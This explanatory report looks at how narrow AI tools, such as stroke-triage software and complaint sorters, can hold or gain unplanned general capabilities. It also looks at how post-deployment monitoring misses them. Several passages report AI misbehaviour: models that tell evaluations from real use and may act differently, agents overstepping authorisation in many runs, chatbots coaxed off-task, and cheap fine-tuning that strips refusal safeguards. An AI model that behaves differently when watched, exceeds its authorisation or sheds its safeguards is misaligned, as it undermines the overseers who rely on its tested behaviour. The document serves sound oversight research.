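# Detecting unintended general capabilities in narrow AI tools after deployment

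## What does it mean for a narrow AI tool to gain general capabilities?

A narrow AI tool is an AI system that an organisation sells, approves or uses for one defined task. Hospitals use such tools to sort scans, banks to score loan applications, and industrial plants to predict when a pump will fail. Buyers and regulators check how well a tool does its task before it enters service, and somebody usually continues to monitor this afterwards, a practice known in medicine as post-market surveillance. General capability is competence across many tasks beyond the defined one. Older tools had little potential for it because their models had learned one task from one kind of data. Some makers now specialise a general model instead, so the model may be able to do more than the tool's label describes.

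Software that flags strokes on brain scans is an example of a narrow AI tool. Many strokes begin when a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. The patient has a CT scan, which waits in a queue until a physician reads it. The software analyzes each scan on arrival and sends an alert if it detects a likely blockage, so that someone looks at the scan sooner. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a regulatory class for such triage software in 2018, when it let Viz.AI market an application called Contact.

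A tool's intended purpose (American regulators say "intended use") is what its maker declares it is for, and regulators judge the tool against that declaration. The intended purpose of stroke triage software is narrow. The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers, explains that the software only flags suspect scans. It does not diagnose or remove scans from the physician's queue, and a scan without a flag may still show a blockage. The agency sent the letter because reports from real-world use suggested that some providers did not know this. A hospital that treats an alert as a diagnosis is using the tool beyond its intended purpose, but this does not show whether the tool can do more than its maker declared.

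The tool contains a model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters by repeatedly correcting the model on examples. A maker can start from random parameters and train on labelled scans alone, or take a base model, a general model that somebody has already trained on broad data, and train it further on a smaller, specialised set. This further training is called fine-tuning, and regulatory papers often call the base model a "foundation model".

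A locked model is one whose parameters do not change in use. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, instead defined a locked algorithm by its behaviour, as one that "provides the same result each time the same input is applied". Fixed parameters are a better test, because the FDA's definition suits an image classifier but suits a language model less well. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question in two ways without any change to their parameters.

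Ordinary software surrounds the model, selecting the scans, comparing the model's output with a threshold and displaying the alert. The model may therefore have latent capabilities, meaning things it can do that the tool never shows. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) formally counts a capability as present if the model's average score, E[*m*(*q*, *p*)], stays clearly above a baseline τ and survives small changes of wording, where *m* is the metric used to score each answer, *q* ranges over a family of questions and *p* over a family of prompts. The paper calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (nudging the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model would need explicit training. For tools in service, a looser definition is more practical, one that also includes whatever a little further training or a new connection would bring out. Under that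 definition, the difference between uncovering an ability and creating one is a matter of degree.

A model has or lacks a capability relative to a family of questions, so a hospital that monitors a model only on brain scans learns very little about what else the model can do.

Situational awareness, a latent capability that bears directly on monitoring, is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, together with the ability to act on that knowledge. Evaluation awareness is the part of it that involves telling a test from real use. A stroke model would have evaluation awareness if it could distinguish a validation set from patients in routine care, and would be acting on it if its answers differed for that reason. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, note that some models have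 detected when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in service. Their report deals mainly with large generative systems, and a stroke classifier may be very different from those, depending on what is inside it.

### Four kinds of narrow tool

The simplest kind of narrow AI tool is a small statistical score. A bank might multiply each of a dozen facts about an applicant by a fixed weight and add up the results. Anyone with access can read the weights, and twelve are too few to encode a second skill or situational awareness. The score may still correlate with something nobody meant it to measure, such as the applicant's neighbourhood, so people could use it for something unplanned.

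A neural network trained from scratch on one task has far more room to gain unintended capabilities. Harrison-AI's *510(k) Summary* (2026), a document for the FDA's clearance process, describes a network at least close to this kind. The product, Annalise Enterprise, checks brain CT scans for acute infarct (tissue damage from a recent stroke), and its network learned from more than 200,000 brain studies that radiologists had labelled. If such a network starts from random parameters, everything it learns comes from the scans and their labels. It could learn to detect other things that a scan shows, perhaps the patient's age or the make of the scanner, and researchers have found medical image models that do this sort of thing. But it has never processed a sentence, so it has no plausible source for language, planning or any knowledge of what a hospital is.

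A narrow model does not become general just because it is large. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply a similar principle for legal purposes. The trade outlet PYMNTS reported that they exclude a model trained only to transcribe speech, even if its training took as much computation as a general-purpose model's. This legal classification does not measure capabilities, but it seems right to give more weight to what a model learned from than to how much computation its training used.

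A narrow tool can also be a fine-tuned general model behind a narrow interface. One example is BriefCase-Triage: CARE Multi-triage CT Body, made by the Israeli company Aidoc. Its January 2026 FDA clearance file describes a locked algorithm, fine-tuned from a foundation model, that flags eleven findings on body scans, including appendicitis and pelvic fracture. The earlier Aidoc product used for comparison flags only a tear in the wall of the aorta, but its algorithm also came from a foundation model. A radiologist who saw only that product's alerts could hardly have known what sort of model produced them.

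It is hard to tell from outside how much general ability such a tool has. A base model trained only on medical images would bring much less of it than one trained on web text, and fine-tuning may remove some of it, which would need to be tested by experiment. The tool could plausibly have anywhere from slightly more general ability than a single-task network to most of what the base model had. Sharing an architecture, or design, with a more capable product does not show that a tool has the same abilities, because two models of one design can have quite different parameters. For example, AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI* reports that an Aidoc tool that drafts text for X-ray reports shares its underlying architecture with the company's abdominal triage product, but this is no evidence that the triage product can write.

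Some narrow tools contain no model of their own and call a general one over a network. A bank's complaint sorter, for example, might send each letter to a supplier's language model with an instruction to reply with one of six categories. The supplier's model has not been specialised, so it keeps all its general abilities, and only the instruction and a filter on the reply make the tool narrow. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models already summarise clinic visits, answer clinical questions and translate patient instructions without specific training for clinical tasks. A tool that calls a general model can have as much unplanned ability as the best one on the market, including any situational awareness that model has.

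In every case, the interface limits what the model can output. A model that can only return yes or no cannot return an essay, even if it could write one through a different interface.

### How a tool "gains" an ability after release

In everyday speech, a tool gains an ability when it can do something it could not do before. For deployed AI tools, "gain" covers four different events, only some of which involve a change in the model.

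One way a narrow tool can appear to gain a capability is that somebody discovers an ability it already had at release. The FDA's May 2026 clearance file for Aidoc's stroke triage tool comes close to an example. An earlier version was cleared for CT angiograms of the head, which are scans with contrast dye in the arteries. Aidoc then tested the same algorithm, unaltered, on multiphase angiograms, which capture several moments as the dye moves through. It flagged 81.4% of the scans with a blockage and correctly passed over 85.5% of those without one. Since the algorithm hadn't changed, it must have had this ability before the study. The example is a modest one because the new scans closely resemble the old, the maker went looking for the ability, and the FDA cleared the wider range of inputs.

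Retraining is the more obvious way for a tool to change. The FDA's 2019 paper describes how adaptive software learns from new cases and the maker deploys the updated version, which may then produce a different output from the same scan. American makers can agree a plan for such changes with the agency in advance. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) entry for Aidoc's eleven-finding tool records no authorised plan, so Aidoc has no such advance permission for it.

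The supplier can also replace the base model while keeping the product's name, screen and instructions the same. This happens most easily when the tool calls a model over a network. Kellogg and colleagues warn that hospitals may not always know when a vendor has updated a language model's parameters. Participants in the NIST workshops also complained that vendors release new features faster than organisations can work out how to monitor them.

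Finally, a new connection can make a previously unusable ability usable. If the complaint sorter is given a search engine, the customer's account history and permission to send email, it may be able to investigate a complaint and answer it, although no parameter has changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, notes that new tools or instructions can alter what a deployed system can accomplish, so evidence about one configuration may not settle important questions about another. Such changes need not come from the supplier. Kellogg and colleagues mention staff who work out prompts for private use and never report them to the organisation.

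A locked model with fixed inputs can "gain" an ability only in the sense that people discover one it already had. A model can be written as a function *f* with parameters θ that turns an input *x* into an output *f*(*x*; θ). Retraining changes θ, and a new base model changes θ and perhaps *f*. A new connection changes what can arrive as *x* or what happens to the output. If none of these changes occurs, the output for each input is fixed at release (or the odds of each output, if the model answers partly at random), and only people's knowledge of those outputs can change.

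"Fixed inputs" here means inputs within a fixed range, such as head scans of one type from adults. New patients keep arriving within that range, and in the third year one of them may be the first whose scan triggers an odd response. To the hospital, this looks exactly as if the model has gained a capability. Keeping inputs fixed is also harder than it sounds. If a model reads free text, its fixed range includes any text at all, which leaves an enormous amount to discover. And if a model has a memory, its own past becomes part of each new input, so freezing its parameters does not keep its inputs fixed.

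### The same accuracy with different abilities

Performance drift is a change over time in how well a tool does its intended task, while capability drift is a change in what the tool can do at all, inside or outside that task. Either can happen without the other.

Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 patients a month for stroke and 100 of them have a blocked artery. The tool flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, so it is right in 900 cases out of 1,000. In June the supplier replaces the tool's single-task network with a fine-tuned general model that also flags 90 of the 100 and 90 of the 900, so July's report is the same as May's. But the new model can also read the text in the corner of the image and recognise a tumour, and with a different output it could write a paragraph about either. The tool's capabilities have drifted a long way without changing its measured performance.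 Now suppose instead that the supplier changes nothing and the hospital buys a new scanner that produces slightly different images. The tool now catches only 80 blockages out of 100, so its performance has drifted even though the model is the same.

The hospital is invented, but experiments support the idea that models with similar overall scores can differ in important ways. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) describes fine-tuning the language model BERT on Amazon reviews 100 times with different random seeds. The resulting classifiers had similar accuracy on familiar data, but tests of eight narrower skills gave a strong signal of how well each would do on unfamiliar data. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that six models completed between 90.3% and 92.5% of their tasks but overstepped their authorisation in 43.4% to 60.5% of runs. In one case, a model opened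 confidential board minutes while preparing a report and another model did not, though the paper treats the report the user saw as identical. Both studies compared different models in tests, and neither followed a tool after deployment, so they do not measure the rate at which deployed tools begin to behave differently from what their scores suggest.

A tool that stops showing an ability may still have it. *CapTrack* (2026) separately measures what a model can do and what it does by default after further training. In many cases, the default behaviour changed substantially while the underlying ability stayed stable under suitable prompts.

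### Evidence outside the purpose

Monitoring mostly compares a tool with its intended purpose. Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of deployed systems into six categories. The most relevant here, functionality monitoring, checks whether a system continues "to work as intended". Their definition also mentions capabilities, so it does not rule out monitoring for unintended ones. The FDA's 2019 paper sorted modifications to medical AI into changes in performance, inputs and intended use. That scheme has no obvious place for an ability that the maker does not claim and the tool does not display.

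Kellogg and colleagues object to task-based monitoring on related grounds. They argue that it assumes a model will perform worse as patients change, and that it may miss emergent behaviour in general models. They would organise monitoring around capabilities instead, but the capabilities they propose to track are ones hospitals already rely on, such as summarising and translating. They support the proposal with a hypothetical hospital rather than a trial. Their scheme might well catch a weakness shared by three summarising tools, but it would not obviously lead anyone to check whether a stroke detector can translate.

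Suppose the stroke tool flags a scan that shows a tumour but no blocked artery. The physician finds no blockage, so the hospital records the scan as a false alarm in its monthly table. If the model was responding to the tumour, the hospital has recorded evidence of an unplanned ability as an error. The central question is whether anyone at the hospital, the maker or the regulator would ever have reason to re-examine such evidence.

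## Have narrow models turned out to know more than they were built for?

Researchers have found narrow models that carry information or skills their makers did not intend, but the well-documented cases are modest. Usually the model has one extra ability, or an internal representation richer than its task seemed to need. Nobody has documented a narrow model that turned out to be a general agent. Several of the cases are also weaker evidence than they first appear, because they show only that an image contains some information, not that a tool trained for another purpose has learned to extract it.

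### Race in medical images

The best-known case began when studies found that AI models for reading chest X-rays wrongly classed Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male ones, although the models received only the image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) investigated whether networks could be recognising race directly. They trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race from three collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 220,000 images, and tested each network on unseen images from its own collection and on the other two.

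The study measures the networks by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen member of a group a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. At identifying Black patients, the networks scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on their own collection and between 0.96 and 0.98 on the others. Similar networks scored 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms.

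The team then tried to work out what the networks were responding to, and mostly failed. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses attached to the images gave at most 0.61. Even a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels, which removes much of the information about bone density, left the score at about 0.96. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left it above 0.95, and the networks still beat chance at 4 by 4 pixels. Noise and blurring lowered the score more, to 0.74–0.80 and 0.64–0.72 respectively. Networks trained on images filtered to keep only fine texture continued to do well after the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays.

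Gichoya and colleagues describe a widespread but unspoken belief among radiologists that they cannot read race from an X-ray, but did not test it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They showed 480 chest X-rays to three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience of chest imaging, who judged sex fairly well but did barely better than guessing on race. A model trained on X-rays and their written reports scored 0.78 for Black patients on the same images. The comparison favours the model somewhat, because the team used race labels to train a small classifier on the model's internal features, while the radiologists had no practice at the task and might improve with training. Monitoring, however, depends on what radiologists would notice in ordinary work, and on race that seems to be almost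 nothing.

Retinal photographs are a similar case. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) used images from 284,335 patients, most of whom had come for diabetic eye screening. Its networks identified sex with an AUC of 0.97 and estimated age with an average error of 3.26 years, compared with 7.06 years for guessing the mean age every time. They were less accurate on other traits. They identified smoking status with an AUC of 0.71, and their estimates of HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, were only slightly better than guessing the average.

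In the main experiments of both studies, though, the researchers trained the networks to predict these traits, so the ability was planned. The results show that the pictures contain the information, so a disease detector that processes the same pictures could learn it. The same goes for *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025), which found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

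The 2021 preprint of the X-ray study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues), includes a test that addresses the question more directly. The researchers trained a network to detect disease on chest X-rays, then removed its final layer, which turns internal features into a diagnosis, and froze everything else. They then trained a new final layer to predict race from the features the disease network already computed. It scored 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. A second network, trained to recognise individual patients across different X-rays, gave similar figures. The journal article's main text omits this test, but other teams have since run versions of it. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that disease models for X-rays, eye images and skin images all carry substantial information about age,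 sex and race.

### Carrying information without using it

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) present the best challenge to these results in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They ran the same frozen-network test on four networks, using Stanford's collection of chest X-rays. A disease detector trained on all patients gave an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients, and one trained only on White patients gave 0.79. A network trained only on everyday photographs also gave 0.78, and even a network with random parameters gave 0.67.

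The photograph network cannot have learned to recognise race in X-rays. The new final layer learned to do so from the network's features, which are useful for describing pictures in general. A high score on this test therefore does not show that training for disease taught the network anything about race. Glocker and colleagues also trained a network on disease, sex and race together, and it beat the frozen disease detector on race by about 0.17. The gap should have been smaller if the disease detector had learned to recognise race well on its own.

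Their other objection is that a network can carry information without using it. Suppose a network turns an image *x* into a list of features *h*(*x*), and its final layer computes a disease score *w*·*h*(*x*), where *w* is a list of weights. A second list of weights, *v*, might give a good race score *v*·*h*(*x*) from the same features. If *w* and *v* are at right angles (*w*·*v* = 0), shifting the features any distance in the direction *v* changes the race score but not the disease score. Real networks are messier than this, and Glocker and colleagues found some statistical association between race and the disease outputs, but no strong evidence that the disease detectors relied on race.

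Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured reliance more directly in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using six frozen image models and 230,697 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. For each patient characteristic, they estimated the part of the model's features that the characteristic could predict linearly, subtracted it, retrained the disease classifier on what remained, and recorded how far its AUC fell. The table gives the results for three of the 24 characteristics.

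| Characteristic | AUC for reading it from the features | Average fall in disease AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The features revealed sex and race more clearly than heart failure, but removing heart failure hurt disease detection at least ten times as much as removing sex or race. This makes sense because heart failure is medically related to what the classifiers were trained to detect. The study acknowledges that the subtraction left nonlinear information behind. A small neural network could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. Nonlinear removal, tested on five characteristics, again affected disease detection least for sex and race, which is reassuring. However, only one of the six models had been trained specifically on chest X-rays, and a network trained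 from start to finish on one hospital's diagnoses could behave differently.

Sceptics also question whether the ability is real or rests on shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but have little to do with the thing of interest. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists several from medicine, including models that recognise a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it. Race prediction may partly rely on shortcuts too. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks on nearly 100,000 heart ultrasound videos from Stanford and tested them at another hospital. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85, but race with only 0.63 to 0.71. The team then varied how strongly race was correlated with age or sex in the data, for example by making most of the White patients men and most of the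 others women. The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. At the top of that range, the network was probably just detecting age or sex.

Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes an extreme example. Researchers trained networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans, and got AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Eating beans presumably leaves no trace in the knee. The networks used patterns such as differences between clinics and X-ray machines, and when the researchers blocked one pattern, the networks learned another.

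The chest X-ray result withstands this objection better than the ultrasound one. The obvious confounders predicted race poorly, even in combination. The networks predicted it well, both at hospitals they had not trained on and when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. But when Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on data in which every group had the same mix of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75. Disease may therefore explain more of the result than the simpler checks suggested, or the rebalanced data may have been harder to learn from for some other reason.

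A network that learns a shortcut, such as recognising which X-ray machine or hospital a scan came from, still has an ability that its maker did not ask for. The objection by Glocker and colleagues is more damaging because it affects what should count as a latent capability. If the term covers anything that a little further training would bring out, a network with random parameters has a latent ability to recognise race. The definition is still usable, but a test that uses further training needs an untrained network for comparison, because only the difference between the two networks' results is evidence of what the tool has learned.

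### Game moves, DNA and video

Experiments with the board game Othello included that comparison from the start. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of the kind used for language on 20 million transcripts of random legal games. Each transcript listed the squares in the order the players filled them. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, and its only task was to continue the list with a legal move.

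After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization could not explain this result, because the error rate was still only 0.02% for another network whose training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

To see how the network did this, Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong for 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when the network had random parameters, so training had produced something like a map of the board.

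They then tested whether the network used the map. Let *x* be the network's internal activity, *B* the real board, and *B′* the same board with one square changed. The researchers adjusted the activity in small steps,

*x′* = *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B′*)/∂*x*,

where *p*(*x*) is the board according to the probe, *L* measures how far that is from *B′*, and α sets the size of the step. After enough steps, the probe reads the altered board. If the network ignores the map, its choice of moves should stay the same. In fact its predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is much better evidence than a successful probe alone, and the studies of race in X-rays have nothing quite like it.

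Later work has mostly strengthened the finding. Li and colleagues had needed nonlinear probes, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that simpler linear ones work if they sort the discs into "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) worried that probes might pick up accidental correlations, so they trained seven different language models on the game and compared their internal features with one another. The features lined up closely, with up to 99% accuracy, which would be surprising if each model had learned its own collection of tricks. The models did less well at looking ahead. With the full set of random games, fewer than 0.1% of their single moves were illegal, but the rate rose to between 3% and 6% when they had to produce two moves in a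 row. With games from real championships, the two-move rate was between 22% and 37%.

Tracking the board is a good way to predict legal moves, so the Othello network's internal map served the task it was trained for. The experiment shows that a model trained only to continue sequences can learn more than surface patterns, but it doesn't show that this network could do anything beyond its task.

*Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) found something closer to a general skill in Evo2, a model trained mainly to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence. Evo2 learned from about 9.3 trillion letters from more than 128,000 genomes, according to *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025). Breslow, Mishra and colleagues tested it for in-context learning, an ability large language models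 are well known for. A model with this ability can work out a rule from examples in the input and apply it to a new case without any change to its parameters. The researchers wrote the same abstract puzzles in two forms, one for language models and one in the letters of DNA.

Evo2 improved with more examples in much the same way as the language models did. The gains were log-linear, so each doubling of the number of examples, whether from one to two or from eight to sixteen, raised accuracy by about the same amount. Breslow and colleagues believe this is the first evidence of in-context learning that arose from genomic data without anyone designing it in.

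This weakens the comforting argument that a narrow model cannot pick up language-like skills if it has never processed language. Finding rules in examples is a fairly general skill, and Evo2 apparently learned it from genomes. Scale probably matters a lot, though. Evo2 is about as large as a medium-sized language model and learned from trillions of DNA letters, whereas the stroke network described earlier learned from a far smaller set of labelled scans.

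Video generators show a wider range of unplanned abilities. Google's Veo 3 produces eight-second clips from a written prompt or a starting image. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) describes prompting it, without further training, with visual problems it had not been trained to solve, such as solving a maze, and treating the resulting clip as its answer. The study presents the results as a sign that video models could become general tools for vision, much as language models did for text.

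In the Veo 3 study, Google's service passed each prompt through a language model, which rewrote it before the video generator received it. The researchers treated the two together as one black box and accepted that the language model had probably found the solution to some tasks. This makes the study weaker as evidence about video models but more relevant to deployed products, because a tool's abilities can come from a component that its users don't know about. The researchers also compared Veo 3 with Veo 2, released a few months earlier, to show how quickly performance was improving. Replacing the base model in a product built on Veo could therefore have added abilities within months.

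### General models behind narrow interfaces

A general language model inside a narrow tool will predictably have other abilities, so the tool stays narrow only if the instructions and filters around the model work. In December 2023, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, got its sales chatbot to write computer code. The following month, a DPD customer trying to trace a parcel got the delivery company's chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless it was. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the service.

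These incidents are funny and did little harm, but they are the clearest examples of deployed narrow tools showing broad competence. They also show that eliciting this competence can take little effort, since the users simply asked.

The FDA regulates some software that advises clinicians as a medical device, depending on the kind of advice it gives. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) instructed two popular language models to give only the unregulated kind. Both readily gave device-like advice anyway, in a range of scenarios. At the time, the FDA had not authorised any language model to give such advice. The study tested general models under instructions rather than a finished hospital product, and a vendor might add filters that work better. But it suggests that an instruction alone is a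 poor way to keep a tool within its intended purpose.

Makers of fine-tuned models have difficulty assessing the risks of abilities nobody has listed. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the general capabilities of a model adapted to one medical task clash with European medical device rules, which expect the maker to define and estimate the risks.

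### Who found these abilities

In almost every case, the discoverers were researchers who had gone looking for the ability.

| Ability | Who found it | How | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race from X-rays (Gichoya and colleagues) | Mostly university researchers | Trained networks on race labels | Before any test on a released product |
| Sex and age from retinal photographs (Poplin and colleagues) | Mainly Google researchers | Trained networks on patient records | Before any test on a released product |
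| Map of the Othello board (Li and colleagues) | University researchers | Probes and altered activity | In a network built for the study |
| In-context learning from DNA (Breslow and colleagues) | University researchers | Puzzles in DNA letters | In the year of Evo2's release |
| Visual problem-solving in Veo 3 | Google's own researchers | Prompts | About two months after release |
| Device-like medical advice (Weissman and colleagues) | University researchers | Prompts with instructions to comply | With models already in public use |
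| Off-topic answers from company chatbots | Customers | Typed requests | For DPD, about a day after an update |

Routine monitoring did not find any of these capabilities. Nobody had deployed the Othello network, so it is not evidence about monitoring, but the medical cases are more informative. The retinal photographs in the study by Poplin and colleagues included screening images from as early as 2007, so for about ten years before the study appeared, clinics had been collecting pictures that revealed a patient's sex. Checking how well clinics detected eye disease would not have revealed this.

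The race study is a partial exception because it began with performance figures. Researchers had noticed that X-ray models made different errors for different groups, which led them to ask what the models could recognise. A hospital that breaks down its error rates by race, sex and age might find a similar clue, but it would be ambiguous. Glocker and colleagues found that some of the published disparities disappeared once they corrected for differences in age and disease between the groups, and Kim and colleagues found that accuracy gaps between racial groups had little to do with how much a model relied on race. Gichoya and colleagues concluded in 2022 that regulators had no strong processes for identifying such capabilities.

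Performance measurements can miss a shortcut even when researchers are looking for one. In *Mask of Truth*, researchers covered parts of medical images to test whether networks relied on irrelevant regions. The accuracy figures gave strong evidence of this for chest X-rays but no sign of it for glaucoma, an eye disease. The researchers warn that the problem may just be harder to detect in glaucoma images.

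Simulated trading algorithms that learn to collude would also be hard to catch, because each one may appear to be doing its job well. The chatbots were the easiest to catch because they answer in free text, so an ordinary customer could discover an extra ability by accident and post the evidence online. Users of a stroke detector that returns only an alert could not discover an extra ability this way.

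## Does training a general model for one task leave it with only that task?

Fine-tuning makes a general model favour one kind of answer, but most of its other abilities usually survive, at least in a form that a little more training can bring back. Fine-tuning can also change how the model behaves on subjects that its training data for the task didn't cover. Nearly all of the evidence comes from experiments on language models, so it applies much more to a bank's complaint sorter than to a stroke network that has only processed scans.

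### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning repeats one small step many times. The model answers a few examples from the specialised data, and a formula called the loss, *T*, scores how wrong the answers are. The training program then shifts the parameters θ slightly in the direction that lowers the score:

θ′ = θ − η∇*T*(θ).

Here ∇*T*, the gradient, lists how strongly each parameter affects the loss, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) note that the learning rate in fine-tuning is often ten to a thousand times lower than in the original training, so the parameters usually don't move far.

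The formula has no term for anything the model could already do. Suppose the model can translate French, and *F* measures its errors at that. To a first approximation, one step of fine-tuning changes *F* by

Δ*F* ≈ −η ∇*F* · ∇*T*.

If the two gradients are at right angles, the product is zero and the model translates as well as before. If they point in roughly opposite directions, *F* rises and the model gets worse at French, which researchers call forgetting. Forgetting is therefore a side effect of training on a new task, and it happens when that training changes parameters that the old ability needs. A model's parameters change only when somebody trains them, so it doesn't lose French through disuse as a person does.

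Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a common size in models of about eight billion parameters, multiplies its input by a matrix *W* of 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves *W* alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter, which consists of two thin matrices. The layer then uses

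*W′* = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*,

where *B* has 4,096 rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. With a rank *r* of 16, the adapter has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, less than 0.8% of the layer.

Adapters such as LoRA make retraining cheap enough for almost any hospital or bank. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoRA runs on a single A100, a common data-centre chip, took 28 to 42 minutes for a model with 14 billion parameters and 94 to 123 minutes for one with 12 billion.

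LoRA leaves the base model's parameters unchanged, so an adapter can override an ability without removing it. Anyone who can detach the adapter gets all the original abilities back. Full fine-tuning overwrites the original parameters, and only experiments can show how much of the model's original ability survives.

### Abilities that come back

Jain and colleagues ran some of the clearest early experiments on this question, using models small enough to inspect. In one, they trained a model to count how often the letters a, b and c appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only b. In some versions, every string in the fine-tuning data had exactly one more b than a, so the model could take the shortcut of counting a's as before and adding one.

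A model that had seen few b-counting examples in its original training learned the shortcut, and its performance at counting a's collapsed. But after fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability. Jain and colleagues call the added part a "wrapper", a small change on top of a largely intact ability. When they retrained fine-tuned models to count a's, those that had originally seen many b-counting examples recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had seen few took about 3,000. A comparison model that had never learned to count a's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

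The team then tried to delete an ability. They trained models to write children's stories, some of which had a plot twist, and fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing twists. Then they retrained the models to write twists again, alongside a control model that had never seen a story with one. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned models put a twist in 44% to 88% of their stories, compared with 31% for the control. Several had an inflated lead because they had never properly stopped writing twists. Two models provide the fairest comparison because they started retraining with twists in 12% of their stories, the same as the control. They reached 44% and 56%.

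The race experiments on X-ray networks needed this kind of comparison, which shows that the fine-tuned models had kept something from before fine-tuning. But their head start was gone after 3,000 steps, when the control also wrote twists in 81% of its stories. In some of the counting experiments, a higher learning rate also did more damage to the original abilities, so we can't conclude that fine-tuning never removes anything.

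### Weakened refusals

Developers fine-tune chat models to refuse harmful requests. If this mostly hides dangerous abilities, later fine-tuning might expose them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less.

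In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning on harmless data at a larger scale. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five ordinary datasets, and gave each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 versions, the share of requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. The kind of data mattered a lot, as the results for two of the models show. Each range covers several datasets and repeated runs.

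| Harmful requests the model complied with | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| Adapter, medical exam or school maths questions | 0.3–1.4% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Adapter, general or coding instructions | 34.0–59.0% | 23.3–33.7% |
| Full fine-tuning, general or coding instructions | 53.5–84.4% | 40.6–70.8% |

Hospitals may not be able to depend on the reassuring result for medical questions. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that adapter training on the same medical exam dataset substantially weakened refusals in the same Llama model. The two studies used different sets of harmful requests and may have used different training settings. Results also vary by chance. Cao and colleagues repeated each run with three random seeds, and the results for one model and dataset differed by as much as 26 points. A safety test of one retrained version is therefore weak evidence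 about the safety of the next.

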